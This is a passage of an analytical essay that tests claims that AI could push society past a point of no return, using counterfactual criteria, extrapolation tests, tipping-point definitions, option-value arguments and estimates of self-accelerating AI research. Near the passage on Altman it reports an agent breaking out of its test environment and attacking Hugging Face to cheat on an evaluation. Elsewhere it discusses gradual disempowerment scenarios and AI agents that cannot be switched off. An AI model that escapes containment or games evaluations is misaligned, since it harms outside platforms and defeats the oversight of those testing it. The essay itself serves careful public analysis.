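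Alfred Stepan argued that Brazil's 1964 military coup might not have happened if President João Goulart had made different choices, such as being stricter with mutinous sailors. Fearon thinks this argument is incomplete because Stepan does not show that a more cautious Goulart could have gone on governing. Advocates of the pause proposed in 2023 likewise need to explain what would have happened when it ended. If companies had resumed where they stopped, the pause might have postponed a loss of control without preventing it.

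### Six criteria

In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed six criteria for judging counterfactuals in world politics. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) goes through them and disputes several. The last column of the table applies the criteria to the claim about 2023.

| Criterion | What it demands | What the pause claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A definite supposition and a definite outcome | Who pauses what, for how long, and a measure of control |
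| Logical consistency | Linking principles that fit with one another and with the supposition | An explanation of losing control that leaves room for a pause |
| Historical consistency | As few changes to well-established facts as possible | A pause that requires little else in 2023 to be different |
| Theoretical consistency | Agreement with well-established theory | A tested theory of what keeps AI under control |
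| Statistical consistency | Agreement with well-established statistical patterns | A record of how pauses in other technologies turned out |
| Projectability | Principles with testable implications elsewhere | Something to check outside the story of the pause |

The demand for logical consistency is particularly hard to meet. Tetlock and Belkin's example is Robert Fogel's claim that the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads. One supporting argument was that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Jon Elster objected that a theory of invention strong enough to predict early cars would presumably predict railroads as well.

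People who warn about AI often expect a loss of control because companies and countries are racing, and none dares to slow down for fear of the others. But if the race is that strong, it would also have prevented a pause.

Virmajoki has a good answer to the general objection. If a culture of bacteria doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, the law of growth rules out 8,000 at the time when there are 4,000. Yet we know that if there had been 8,000 then, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. We can suppose one change and let the ordinary laws take over. We can therefore suppose a pause in AI, but the ordinary laws then include the race, which would start again when the pause ended unless the pause had changed what drove it. So the claim is coherent only if its advocate adds a permanent pause or a reason why the competitors would have behaved differently afterwards.

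Projectability is the most useful of the six because it can let researchers test part of a counterfactual. Suppose the linking principle is that safety research catches up when AI capability stands still. A model released for download in 2023 has about the same capability today, since anyone can run the same files. Researchers could compare how well they can predict and restrain its behaviour now with how well they could when it came out. If they have made little progress in three years, it would be hard to believe that a six-month pause would have been enough.

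Such a test would not be decisive. Most researchers moved on to newer models, and some have used them as research tools, which a pause would have denied them. Virmajoki argues more generally that a prediction may fail because of an auxiliary assumption and not the principle itself.

Without tests of this kind, people tend to choose the counterfactual that suits them. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that each school of thought could support its preferred counterfactuals, and the political scientist Jack Levy observes that leaders defend their policies by claiming that the alternatives would have been disastrous. If an AI company never paused, it can say that a pause would have let a less careful rival take the lead, while a campaigner can say that a pause would have kept everyone safe. Neither claim can be checked directly, because the pause never happened.

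Virmajoki is less worried than Tetlock and Belkin, and would rather map the histories that each theory allows than look for a single correct one. That is sensible for planning, because a government should prepare for several futures. But if the theories split evenly on whether the pause would have worked, this approach doesn't help settle the question.

### Questions far from any data

Statisticians can measure how far a counterfactual lies from anything on record. Suppose data on workers with ordinary amounts of schooling show that an extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's annual income. A straight-line model then also implies that fifty extra years would add $50,000. The calculation is just as easy, and the answer is silly. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, prove a general version of this. If two models agree where the data are, their predictions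 elsewhere can differ by at most

(L₁ + L₂) × d

where d is the distance from the data and L₁ and L₂ are the steepest slopes that the models allow. Near the data, it makes little difference which model a researcher chooses. Far away, the choice of model can determine the answer.

King and Zeng's simplest test is whether a counterfactual question lies inside the data. With one variable, "inside" means between the smallest and largest values on record. With two, it means inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph, and the idea extends to any number of variables. King and Zeng applied the test to one of the most common questions in political science, the effect of democracy. Their data included 5,814 records, each covering one country in one year. They asked what would have happened if every autocracy had been a full democracy and every full democracy an autocracy. Only 28.4%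 of these questions fell inside the data. The question of Poland returning to autocracy in 1990 fell inside, because the records include autocracies resembling Poland, but the question of Canada becoming an autocracy in 1996 fell outside.

The pause fails this test whatever else a researcher measures, because no year on record had a worldwide pause in AI. A variable for such a pause is zero in every year, so any question about what happens when it is one lies outside the data. *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (King and Zeng, 2007), the plainer companion article, explains why a more sophisticated model would not help. Without better data or better theory, the researcher can only ask a different question, such as one about a pause by one company or in one country.

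With tipping points, a question can pass the test and still be unsafe, because the proof assumes that slopes are limited, which rules out sudden jumps. Suppose a researcher has watched r rise from −0.2 to 0.5 and asks what would happen if it went back to 0.2. The question passes because 0.2 is inside the range she has observed. Yet x would stay up in the cubic system and fall back in its steep, reversible twin.

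She has seen r at 0.2 only before the jump. If she adds a second variable, the highest value r has reached so far, the test shows that her question is outside the data. The two variables are equal in every observation she has, but in her question they are 0.2 and 0.5. King and Zeng say that their test depends on the choice of variables, and for claims about irreversible change, those variables have to include the driver's past peak. With that variable included, a return to the AI of 2021 is also outside the data, although the world has already been through 2021.

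Some critics say such tests are too strict and have proposed measures that rely on assumptions about how the data arose. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, concede that their own measures may be too conservative if those assumptions are correct, but say that researchers usually can't be certain of them. Researchers can't be certain of them for a pause in AI, because nobody has a well-tested theory of how societies would respond to one.

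### Scenarios in which nobody fights back

Other counterfactual arguments concern the future. Several writers describe AI gradually taking over economic, cultural and political decisions until people can no longer regain control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines two of these scenarios, by Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025) and by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). He objects that their feedback loops only reinforce the danger and that society slides towards disaster without much opposition. He would replace the single path with "branching sociotechnical pathways", which depend on how people interpret AI, whether they organise for or against it, and what institutions their countries already have.

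In terms of the formal definition, Jedlička accuses these writers of making A too small. A claim about a point of no return must show that every path leads to disempowerment, and describing one plausible path does not show this. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the rural workers who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI.

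Defenders of the gradual scenarios can reply that people will lose these options as AI advances. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If AI can do their jobs, the employer may not mind if they walk out. Jedlička reports that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to hold off a possible revolution. Such a scenario amounts to a claim that A shrinks over time, which researchers can investigate directly. For example, they could check whether strikes now win less than they did a few years ago in occupations that AI can largely perform.

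There is good evidence that people resist new technologies, but much less that resistance sends a technology onto a different branch. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. He also cites railway gauges, the distance between the rails. In Britain an Act of 1846 settled a long conflict between rival gauges, and in the United States the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one gauge replace more than twenty. These outcomes had lasting effects, but trains would have run whichever gauge won. A branch matters to a claim about a point of no return only if it changes whether people can reach G.

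Jedlička calls his historical analogies heuristic and says he offers no systematic procedure for building scenarios. One could start by collecting cases more evenly. Fearon notes that researchers who study only cases where something happened cannot easily tell what caused it. A fair list would include technologies that met little resistance, survived strong resistance, or were stopped by it. The share that changed course would give a rough starting probability for the AI branches.

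Detailed scenarios need particular caution. A story with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of happening, has about a 3% chance of coming true as told. A critic who answers one such story with another shows that other outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are.

Some branches are also not actions. A government can pass a law, but no one can order a mass movement into existence. For the government, a popular revolt against AI is an event to forecast rather than an option in A, though it is closer to an option for the people who might take part. A claim about a point of no return therefore has to specify whose actions it covers.

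Jedlička's institutional branches are the easiest to test. He expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their laws and welfare systems differ, whereas he reads the gradual scenarios as assuming that AI spreads fairly uniformly. Every two years, researchers could measure how many hiring, lending and welfare decisions officials and managers leave to AI in each place. His case would be weaker if the three converged despite their different institutions, while divergence would count against the gradual scenarios. Even if they diverged, all three could still pass a point of no return.

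He adds that predictions about AI can change what they predict. If customers believe a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A warning that society is approaching a point of no return might similarly provoke the laws and protests that prevent it. An announcement that society has already passed the point could have the opposite effect, because people who believe it have no reason to try the remedies that would prove it wrong.

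### Consistent stories that disagree

Checking counterfactuals in these ways rules out some positions. Suppose someone says that the world passed the point of no return in 2023 and also that it must pause AI now to keep control. These claims contradict each other if they assume the same goal and the same possible actions. The speaker may mean that people can't get back to the world of 2019 but can still avoid something worse. That view is reasonable, but it involves two goals and needs separate evidence for each.

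However, a counterfactual can meet every standard of clarity and consistency and still be false. The cubic system and its twin both fit the whole record, but someone who trusts the wrong one will be wrong about whether lowering the driver r now would bring x back. She will still be right that the jump would not have happened if people had stopped raising r at 0.38, because in either system x would have stayed at about −0.63.

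Even a perfect argument that a pause in 2023 would have kept AI under control would therefore leave open whether people could regain control today. It would show that the jump was avoidable, but an avoidable jump may still be reversible by turning the driver back down.

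## When a tipping claim is only a metaphor

Critics often call AI tipping claims untestable. That word covers at least four situations, and the claimant has failed to make a claim in only one of them.

| What stands in the way of a test | Example | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has said anything definite | "AI has taken us over the edge" | Ask the claimant what would show it to be false |
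| A test would need a second civilization | "Adults in 2040 will write worse unaided than if chatbots had arrived ten years later" | Argue from a counterfactual and test its principles elsewhere |
| The result comes only after the event | "Courts will stop accepting photographs as evidence by 2032 and will not go back by 2042" | Write the prediction down and wait |
| Only the parts of the claim can be tested | "Worldwide, reliance on AI and loss of skill feed each other with a loop gain above 1" | Measure each link in the loop |

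The example about adults' writing is clear and includes a quantity and a date, but it compares our history with one that never happened. Anyone will be able to check the example about photographs in 2042, so calling it untestable today means only that it is a forecast. Researchers can measure each link in the loop, but how the links combine across eight billion people remains a matter of judgment.

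A clear forecast can become a metaphor if the forecaster stops letting anything count against it. Suppose someone predicts that courts will stop accepting photographs as evidence by 2042. The courts still accept them that year, but the forecaster replies that real trust in photographs has gone and only the formality remains.

A metaphor can be true and useful. People who say they are drowning in email mean that they have more than they can handle, and we know not to take the drowning literally. A tipping metaphor becomes misleading when people draw conclusions from its literal meaning, such as that a threshold exists and that crossing it is irreversible.

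### Five questions

Five questions are enough to tell a metaphorical tipping claim from other tipping claims. What is the state variable? What is the driver? What mechanism makes the change reinforce itself? What would a return to the earlier state look like? What observation would count against the claim?

An ecologist who says that a lake has tipped can answer all five questions. The state variable is the clarity of the water, and the driver is the phosphorus load. The mechanism is competition between algae and water plants. The lake would count as having returned if the water cleared within, say, ten years of a given cut in phosphorus. The ecologist would be wrong if the lake cleared as soon as phosphorus fell back to the level at which the water had turned murky.

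Some omissions weaken a tipping claim more than others. Someone who gives no mechanism can still make a definite forecast, though we have less reason to believe it. Someone who can't describe how the system would return to its earlier state may still be right that it changed suddenly. But a claim that names no state variable, no driver and no observation that would count against it is only a metaphor.

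Abrams and colleagues propose four questions of their own. Three ask for evidence of the properties in their definition of a tipping point, and the fourth asks what value judgments come with the label. *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) includes an example that shows why the fourth is worth asking. In December 2023 Haitham Al Ghais, the head of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC, warned that pressure against fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Campaigners against fossil fuels might have agreed with his prediction and welcomed it. Because he named no state variable, a reader can tell that he would dislike the outcome but not what is supposed to tip.

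### Silicon Boundaries

In March 2026, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs launched a three-year programme with a much stronger warning than most. In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott define a boundary as the threshold at which the instability that AI and related technologies contribute to society outweighs their benefits. They say crossing one may lead to irreversible tipping points "from which society cannot recover", and they think society may already have crossed some of these boundaries.

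A boundary in this sense is a break-even point, not a tipping point. Suppose that u units of AI use bring a benefit of 10u and do harm of u². The boundary is at u = 10, where the two are equal. Nothing happens to society at that point. Net benefit is +9 at u = 9, 0 at u = 10 and −11 at u = 11, and reducing u restores the earlier values. Net benefit peaks at u = 5, well before the boundary, and each further unit does more harm than good. A tipping point could lie at u = 3, at u = 30, or nowhere. Claiming one near the boundary requires separate evidence that feedback takes over there.

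The March report answers some of the five questions better than others. It offers many candidate state variables, since Thomä and Caldecott list more than thirty boundaries in nine categories, from loneliness and political polarisation to data centres' water use. They give no value for any boundary, and describe definitions and thresholds as "under preparation". The report also doesn't settle on a driver. A chart comparing carbon with silicon gives 1.5 °C of warming for carbon, but for silicon it has question marks next to screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power. These could move in different directions, for example if people spent less time on screens because AI agents were doing more of their work.

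The carbon half of the chart is also less well grounded than it looks. In Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's launch statement, Thomä contrasts the movable thresholds of AI with the "relatively clear physical thresholds" of climate, such as 1.5 °C. Kopp and colleagues argue that 1.5 °C is a policy benchmark, which governments chose largely on evidence of economic harm and of what mattered to vulnerable countries. They cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which people at the international climate negotiations commonly mistook it for a physical threshold.

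Thomä says that the boundaries interact and often reinforce one another, which could describe a feedback loop, but he doesn't trace one. The report describes tipping dynamics in most of its categories as still "under analysis". Its striking comparisons concern the size of a harm, which doesn't establish a tipping point, because a large harm can grow steadily and fade again when its cause does. For example, Thomä and Caldecott cite a finding that loneliness raises the risk of death by 26%, about as much as smoking 15 cigarettes a day, and infer that a tipping point could in effect turn most people into chain smokers.

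The most definite claim about return is in the category on rights and consent. Developers could place AI agents on blockchains or other distributed networks with no single point where anyone can switch them off, so society could not recall them even after the harm was plain. The claim is that a driver cannot fall, and engineers could test it in parts by releasing a harmless agent on such a network and trying to remove it. Elsewhere the two men ask how society can "return to safety" where it has already crossed a boundary, which fits poorly with tipping points from which it cannot recover.

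The answer to the last question, about contrary evidence, is the hardest to find. Thomä and Caldecott allow for a "Goldilocks" scenario in which the fears turn out to be overblown, so they accept that they could be wrong. But they hold that boundaries move outwards when regulation, education and institutions improve, and inwards when these decay. If a country stays stable at twice the expected level of AI use, or falls apart at half that level, its boundary may have moved. A threshold can legitimately depend on several conditions, as most real ones do, but the forecaster has to say beforehand how far each condition moves it.

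The programme has promised some of what is missing. Its six workstreams are to cover expert-scored indicators for the boundaries, causal pathways and the size of the risks, scenarios, jobs and skills, tools for investors, and policy recommendations. In an earlier version of its *Silicon Boundaries* web page, the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group put off defining thresholds until the boundaries were established. By December 2026 the group listed 45 boundaries, called the evidence behind them "less settled" than the physics behind planetary boundaries, and said it was now defining workable thresholds.

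Its publications since March mostly serve investors. *What do investors believe about AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) introduces a research note with fifteen questions on which reasonable people might disagree, such as whether to slow AI down, and seven typical sets of answers. This is a survey of opinions, and no set of answers implies a threshold. *What does Anthropic mean for the safe operating space for AI?* (Caldecott, 2026) comes closer to measurement. Caldecott and Thomä find that the AI company Anthropic directly touches 20 of the 45 boundaries. Anthropic's record may ease the pressure on 4 of these, may add to it on 8, and is mixed on the other 8. The charts of where society stands are marked "Illustrative schematic only, not estimates".

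An assessment like that is a bit like a list of the streams that carry phosphorus into a lake, made without knowing how much phosphorus the lake can take. The assessment is useful, and a company may change what it does because of it, but it can't show that a tipping point is close.

But the same assessment could be used to make a testable claim. Caldecott notes that answers from Anthropic's Claude models give people less reason to visit the publishers whose work the answers draw on. The state variable could be the number of reporters in a country, and the driver could be the share of news questions that people put to chatbots. If fewer visits meant fewer reporters, and thinner newspapers led still more readers to use chatbots, that feedback would be the mechanism. A return would be a recovery in the number of reporters within five years of a law that made AI companies pay publishers, and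 it would count against the tipping claim. Doing the same for each of the 45 boundaries would probably show that many of them describe serious harms with no tipping point.

### Past the event horizon

In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened an essay with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." An event horizon is the surface around a black hole beyond which nothing, including light, can escape. Physicists can calculate where it is, and for a black hole that doesn't spin, it lies about three kilometres from the centre for every solar mass. They also expect that a person falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing unusual while crossing the horizon.

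In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman writes that the approach to superintelligence has so far been "much less weird" than one would think. This fits his metaphor of an event horizon, which people could cross without noticing. But he gives no equivalent of a black hole's mass, which determines where the horizon is, so a reader can't work out whether people crossed it in 2025, in 2017 or not yet. Taken alone, his claim that we have crossed it has no state variable, no driver and nothing that would count against it.

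The rest of the essay is more definite. Altman describes several loops in which AI tools help researchers build better AI, AI revenue pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build other robots. He calls the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point where AI begins to improve itself. Researchers can test this claim in parts, by measuring how much AI speeds up research and how much better the resulting AI is. It is also a much weaker claim, because a loop with a gain of 0.5 has begun but will only double any initial push and then stop.

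Altman also writes that progress is "one smooth curve" which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Exponential growth looks that way from every point on the curve, so its shape can't single out June 2025 or any other date. A smooth path can still have a point of no return, but the evidence for it would have to come from what people can no longer do.

Altman's later statements point the other way on this. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that in September he wanted AI development to be paced. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that on 30 November he called for limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become. The same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Perhaps Altman thinks that superintelligence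 is now inevitable but that people can still decide how fast it comes and how far it surpasses them. That position is coherent, and it leaves people far more options than they would have inside a black hole.

In July 2026 Altman told a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's idea with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expects an unmistakable break. In Altman's version, the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that people could therefore treat each new capability as another sign that it has arrived. A year with little visible change would presumably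 also be consistent with Altman's claim.

Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, supplied the missing test in the same article. He said the singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, in addition to escaping. The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. One may disagree with Jackson's criteria, but two people could use them to settle whether the next incident qualifies.

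### Catastrophe theory

The vocabulary of sudden change has gone beyond the evidence before. In 1972 the French mathematician René Thom published a book on how smooth changes in conditions can produce abrupt changes of form. One result concerned systems that settle at the lowest point of a smooth landscape. If such a system has no more than four drivers, its typical jumps take only seven basic shapes, which Thom called the elementary catastrophes.

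The most popular of them, the cusp, describes the resting points of

dx/dt = a + bx − x³

With b fixed at 1, this is the familiar cubic equation, with a in place of r. The extra driver, b, determines whether the system can jump. When b falls from 1 to 0.25, the range of a that allows two stable states shrinks from ±0.385 to ±0.048. When b is zero or negative, there is only one stable state for any value of a.

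The British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the cusp to subjects as varied as stock-market crashes and prison riots. His best-known example was a dog that is both angry and afraid. Rage alone makes it attack and fear alone makes it run, but a dog that is very angry and very afraid may do either, and may switch abruptly from one to the other. Journalists compared catastrophe theory with the invention of calculus.

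In 1977 and 1978, the mathematicians Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler published long critiques of the applications of catastrophe theory. They objected that modellers had assigned numbers to quantities such as aggression without showing that these could be measured on any scale, and that the mathematics often added little to what the modellers had assumed. Thom's theorem was sound, but it applies only to certain kinds of system, and nobody had shown that dogs or prisons were among them. Within a few years the theory had largely gone out of fashion in the social sciences. Some economists, notably J. Barkley Rosser, later argued that their colleagues had rejected good models along with bad ones.

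The theory did better in physics, where it explains the bright lines that sunlight makes on the floor of a swimming pool. A physicist can measure the position of a line and the shape of the water's surface. The pool and the dog involve the same family of mathematics, but the theory worked better for the pool mostly because physicists could say what x, a and b were, which no one could do for the dog. Zeeman's prison model did use records from a real prison, but one run of records is weak evidence for a cusp, for the same reasons that one history of AI is weak evidence for a tipping point.

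### Should scientists drop the term?

Kopp and colleagues think that climate research has a similar problem today. They doubt that the concept of a "tipping point" can yield much insight now that researchers apply it to things as different as the Atlantic circulation, social cohesion, the price of clean energy and food waste. Manjana Milkoreit, a political scientist, had already warned about overuse in a 2023 article titled "Social tipping points everywhere?"

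They also object that the word "point" implies a single threshold to be discovered. In one NASA climate model, the Atlantic circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under exactly the same path of greenhouse gases. If the real ocean behaves this way, research can't find the level of warming at which the circulation tips, because the outcome depends partly on chance. The idea was first applied to society in the mid-twentieth century, when Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling described how American neighbourhoods "tipped" from white to Black once the non-white population passed a certain share. Later data have put that model in dispute.

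Some of the criticism concerns the effect on the public, where the evidence is thinner. Kopp and colleagues hypothesise that talk of tipping points encourages fatalism, and that scientists will lose credibility if the world passes an announced threshold and nothing dramatic follows. In the one randomised experiment they describe, people who read about nonlinear climate change were no more or less convinced that climate change could be controlled than people who read about steady change.

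Their most useful proposal for AI is that governments should use the idea of a tipping point only when officials can name something they would do if they knew one was close and would not do otherwise. If a ministry would fund AI-free writing lessons whether pupils' skills were declining steadily or about to collapse, it can fund them without settling the dispute about tipping.

Abrams and colleagues, who include Milkoreit, would rather define the term more precisely than drop it. They write that a change that lacks one of their three properties may be an important transition, but that researchers shouldn't call it a tipping point in the strict sense. They describe thresholds that shift with other conditions, as in the Amazon, which answers the complaint about single thresholds. They also list chance fluctuations among the causes of tipping, which covers the NASA model.

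This checklist deals with most of the scientific objections but does less about public use, since newspapers and company executives won't consult a sustainability journal. Kopp and colleagues propose a more modest remedy that might catch on. They suggest that writers say whether they mean "tipping point" rhetorically, as the straw that breaks the camel's back, or are claiming a change that is self-reinforcing, abrupt and irreversible. By either standard, most of the Silicon Boundaries couldn't be called tipping points until somebody identifies a feedback for them.

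Abrams and colleagues think the case for precaution is stronger because the thresholds are complicated and poorly mapped. That is reasonable for an ice sheet, where physicists know of a feedback but are unsure where it takes over. The argument doesn't carry over to a system in which nobody knows whether there is a threshold.

### Acting without proof

Thomä and Caldecott take the same line about AI. Unsettled science does not mean that the boundaries don't exist, they argue, and the stakes are too high to "wait and see". Set out in full, the precautionary argument goes roughly like this:

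1. If AI takes society past a point of no return, the loss will be enormous and permanent.
2. Nobody can rule out that this will happen.
3. By the time anyone could prove it, it would be too late to prevent.
4. People should act to prevent enormous, permanent losses without waiting for proof.
5. So people should restrict AI now.

The third premise is fair, since the test that Börner and Dijkstra designed for single histories works only in hindsight. The second premise is the weak one, because the argument works just as well if "AI" is replaced with "restricting AI" throughout. A world that slows AI down might fail to find a vaccine before the next great pandemic, or let a dictatorship build an unassailable lead, and nobody can rule that out either. People would then have a duty to restrict AI and a duty not to. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the same objection to strong versions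 of the precautionary principle in general, arguing that they forbid every course of action, including doing nothing.

The version of the precautionary principle that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration is more careful. It applies to threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it rules out only a lack of *full* scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. So it assumes there is already some reason to think the threat is real.

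For AI, the second premise would have to become something like "there is evidence of a mechanism by which AI could cause a permanent loss, and restricting AI would make permanent losses less likely overall." The evidence need not be strong. The drop in unassisted detection among Polish colonoscopists is confounded and may be temporary, but it is a better reason to worry about lost skill than the mere thought that anything might happen.

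Choosing a precaution also requires knowing the mechanism. If the danger is that people forget how to do things, they need regular practice without AI. If the danger is that nobody can switch off agents on a distributed network, developers need to build in a switch. A cap on total computing power might do very little about either danger.

Uncertainty about a threshold's position affects how much precaution makes sense. Kopp and colleagues imagine that scientists knew for certain that ice sheets and coral reefs were doomed above 1.50 °C. Stopping at 1.49 °C might then justify enormous effort, perhaps even spraying particles into the stratosphere. But a recent review put the threshold for the Atlantic circulation somewhere between 1.4 and 8.0 °C. If every value in that range were equally likely, each extra tenth of a degree would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance of crossing it.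 Every tenth would then be worth avoiding, but no single one would justify an emergency effort. The analogous policy for AI, if there is a threshold at all, is steady restraint across the whole range of capability rather than an emergency effort to stop at one level.

### When keeping options open is worth the price

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, made a better argument than "the stakes are too high." If one choice is final, the other can be revised, and people expect to learn something in the meantime, the revisable choice has an extra value that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out.

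Suppose an education ministry is considering whether to hand writing lessons over to AI and close the courses that train teachers of writing. There is a 90% chance that this works well, for a gain of 100. There is a 10% chance that pupils stop learning to write and, with the teachers gone, the country never recovers, for a loss of 500. Going ahead now is worth

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40

on average, which is better than the zero the ministry gets if it never goes ahead. But suppose it can run a trial for a year first, and the trial will show which case it is in. The delay reduces the gain from 100 to 90, and the ministry avoids the loss entirely. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, about twice as much, although harm was unlikely and going ahead was a good bet.

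The advantage depends on each of the assumptions:

| Assumptions | Go ahead now | Run the trial first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 40 | 81 |
| Harm can be undone, for a total loss of 50 | 85 | 81 |
| The trial teaches nothing, and the ministry then goes ahead | 40 | 31 |
| The chance of harm is 1% | 94 | 89 |

If the harm can be undone, it is better to go ahead and correct mistakes. Abrams and colleagues similarly recommend preventing changes that nobody could reverse and adjusting along the way for those that people could. There is a real danger that a one-year trial would cause delay without revealing anything useful, because a year is too short to show an effect that builds up over a child's whole schooling.

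The last row shows why even this argument needs evidence of a mechanism. Waiting is better only if the chance of permanent harm is above about 2%, and someone who can say only that harm is conceivable has no grounds for putting that chance at 10% rather than one in a million. Delay may also risk permanent losses. If waiting brought more than about an 8% chance of some other permanent loss of 500, the ministry in the first row would do better to go ahead.

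Instead of waiting, the ministry could also go ahead everywhere but keep a few training courses open, so that any harm could be undone for a total loss of 50. If the reserve costs 3, the plan is worth 85 − 3 = 82, slightly more than the trial. Paying some people to keep working without AI and requiring that systems can be switched off are similar precautions, and they can be taken without knowing where a threshold lies.

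This reasoning supports the warning that AI could take society past a point of no return, but not the claim that it already has. Once the last teacher of writing is gone and nobody can train another, the year's delay costs the ministry 10 and saves nothing.

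## Five AI claims put to the test

People who warn that AI could take civilization past a point of no return usually mean one of five things. People may lose skills for good, populations of AI agents may settle on an opinion and stay there, AI research may begin to accelerate itself, people may gradually lose influence over their own institutions, or one set of values or rulers may become permanent. Each claim has a serious version, but some of these have much better answers than others to the questions that separate a tipping claim from a metaphor.

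### Lost skills and agents that agree

Park and colleagues make the strongest version of the claim about skills. They predict that a society that relied on AI for a decade would need centuries to recover, and they name a state variable, a driver and a mechanism. Researchers could refute the claim for any one skill by taking the AI away and finding that the skill came back, but they can test it only in part for the whole world. Studies of doctors and students give some reason to worry about what people can do without AI, but none has yet shown a loss that persists after people stop using it.

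De Marzo and colleagues claim that a group of AI agents can tip to an opinion and keep it after the agents that pushed it have gone. This claim does much better, because they named the state variable and the driver and varied the driver in both directions. The claim is true for some combinations of model, topic and wording and false for others, so researchers have to measure again for each new generation of models. It is still an analogy when applied to people.

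### Runaway AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity could design better machines, and that the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They use the term for an acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less", and say preliminary evidence suggests it could happen. The co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research.

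The mechanism they consider most urgent runs through software, because better chips take years to design and manufacture. AI systems that can do research enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce improves the AI, and the improved AI goes back to work almost at once. But ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Chan and colleagues write the balance as

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1 − β)

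Here A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps, given that researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that runs twice as efficiently lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up as the software improves only if the ratio λ/β, called r, is above 1. This ratio is in effect the loop gain.

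Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three branches of AI research, with central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging the three branches gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The table uses a β of 1.01 and a range of values for r, and it starts from software that doubles in quality every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues do.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings |
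|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 1.21 times as long | 8 years |
| 1 | the same time | 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times as long | 17 months |
| 2 | half as long | 9 months |

In the third row, which uses the average estimate, progress ends up more than ten times as fast as it began. But the data do not rule out the first row. The 90% interval is entirely above 1 for only one of the three branches. For the other two, it extends down to 0.73 and 0.38.

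The estimate also depends on the starting speed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Training speed therefore doubled about every nine months, and starting from that rate would turn the 17 months into almost three years. This measure is narrower, though, because it leaves out most of what companies now do to a model after pretraining.

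Chan and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the estimates of r. Computing power grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress that Ho and Whitfill credit to research may have come from bigger computers, which would make r too high. Leaving out improvements made after pretraining would make it too low. Nobody has settled what A should measure, either. More efficient AI gives a company more researchers and more capable AI gives it better ones, and there is no agreed way to combine the two.

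These estimates all assume that AI does the whole job. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on an index of AI capability raised research productivity by at least 15%. From reported gains in engineers' output, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that multiplies productivity by 2.4, compared with 4 at the 15% threshold. Today's loop gain is about 0.6. They call the calculation rough and add that the productivity gain per point has been increasing.

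Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI had automated the research. Their argument is compatible with the figure of 0.6. If both are right, the loop gain will pass 1 at some unknown point between today's partial automation and full automation.

#### What the companies' figures show

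OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers one link in the loop, how much research its agents can do. It estimates that in October the agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

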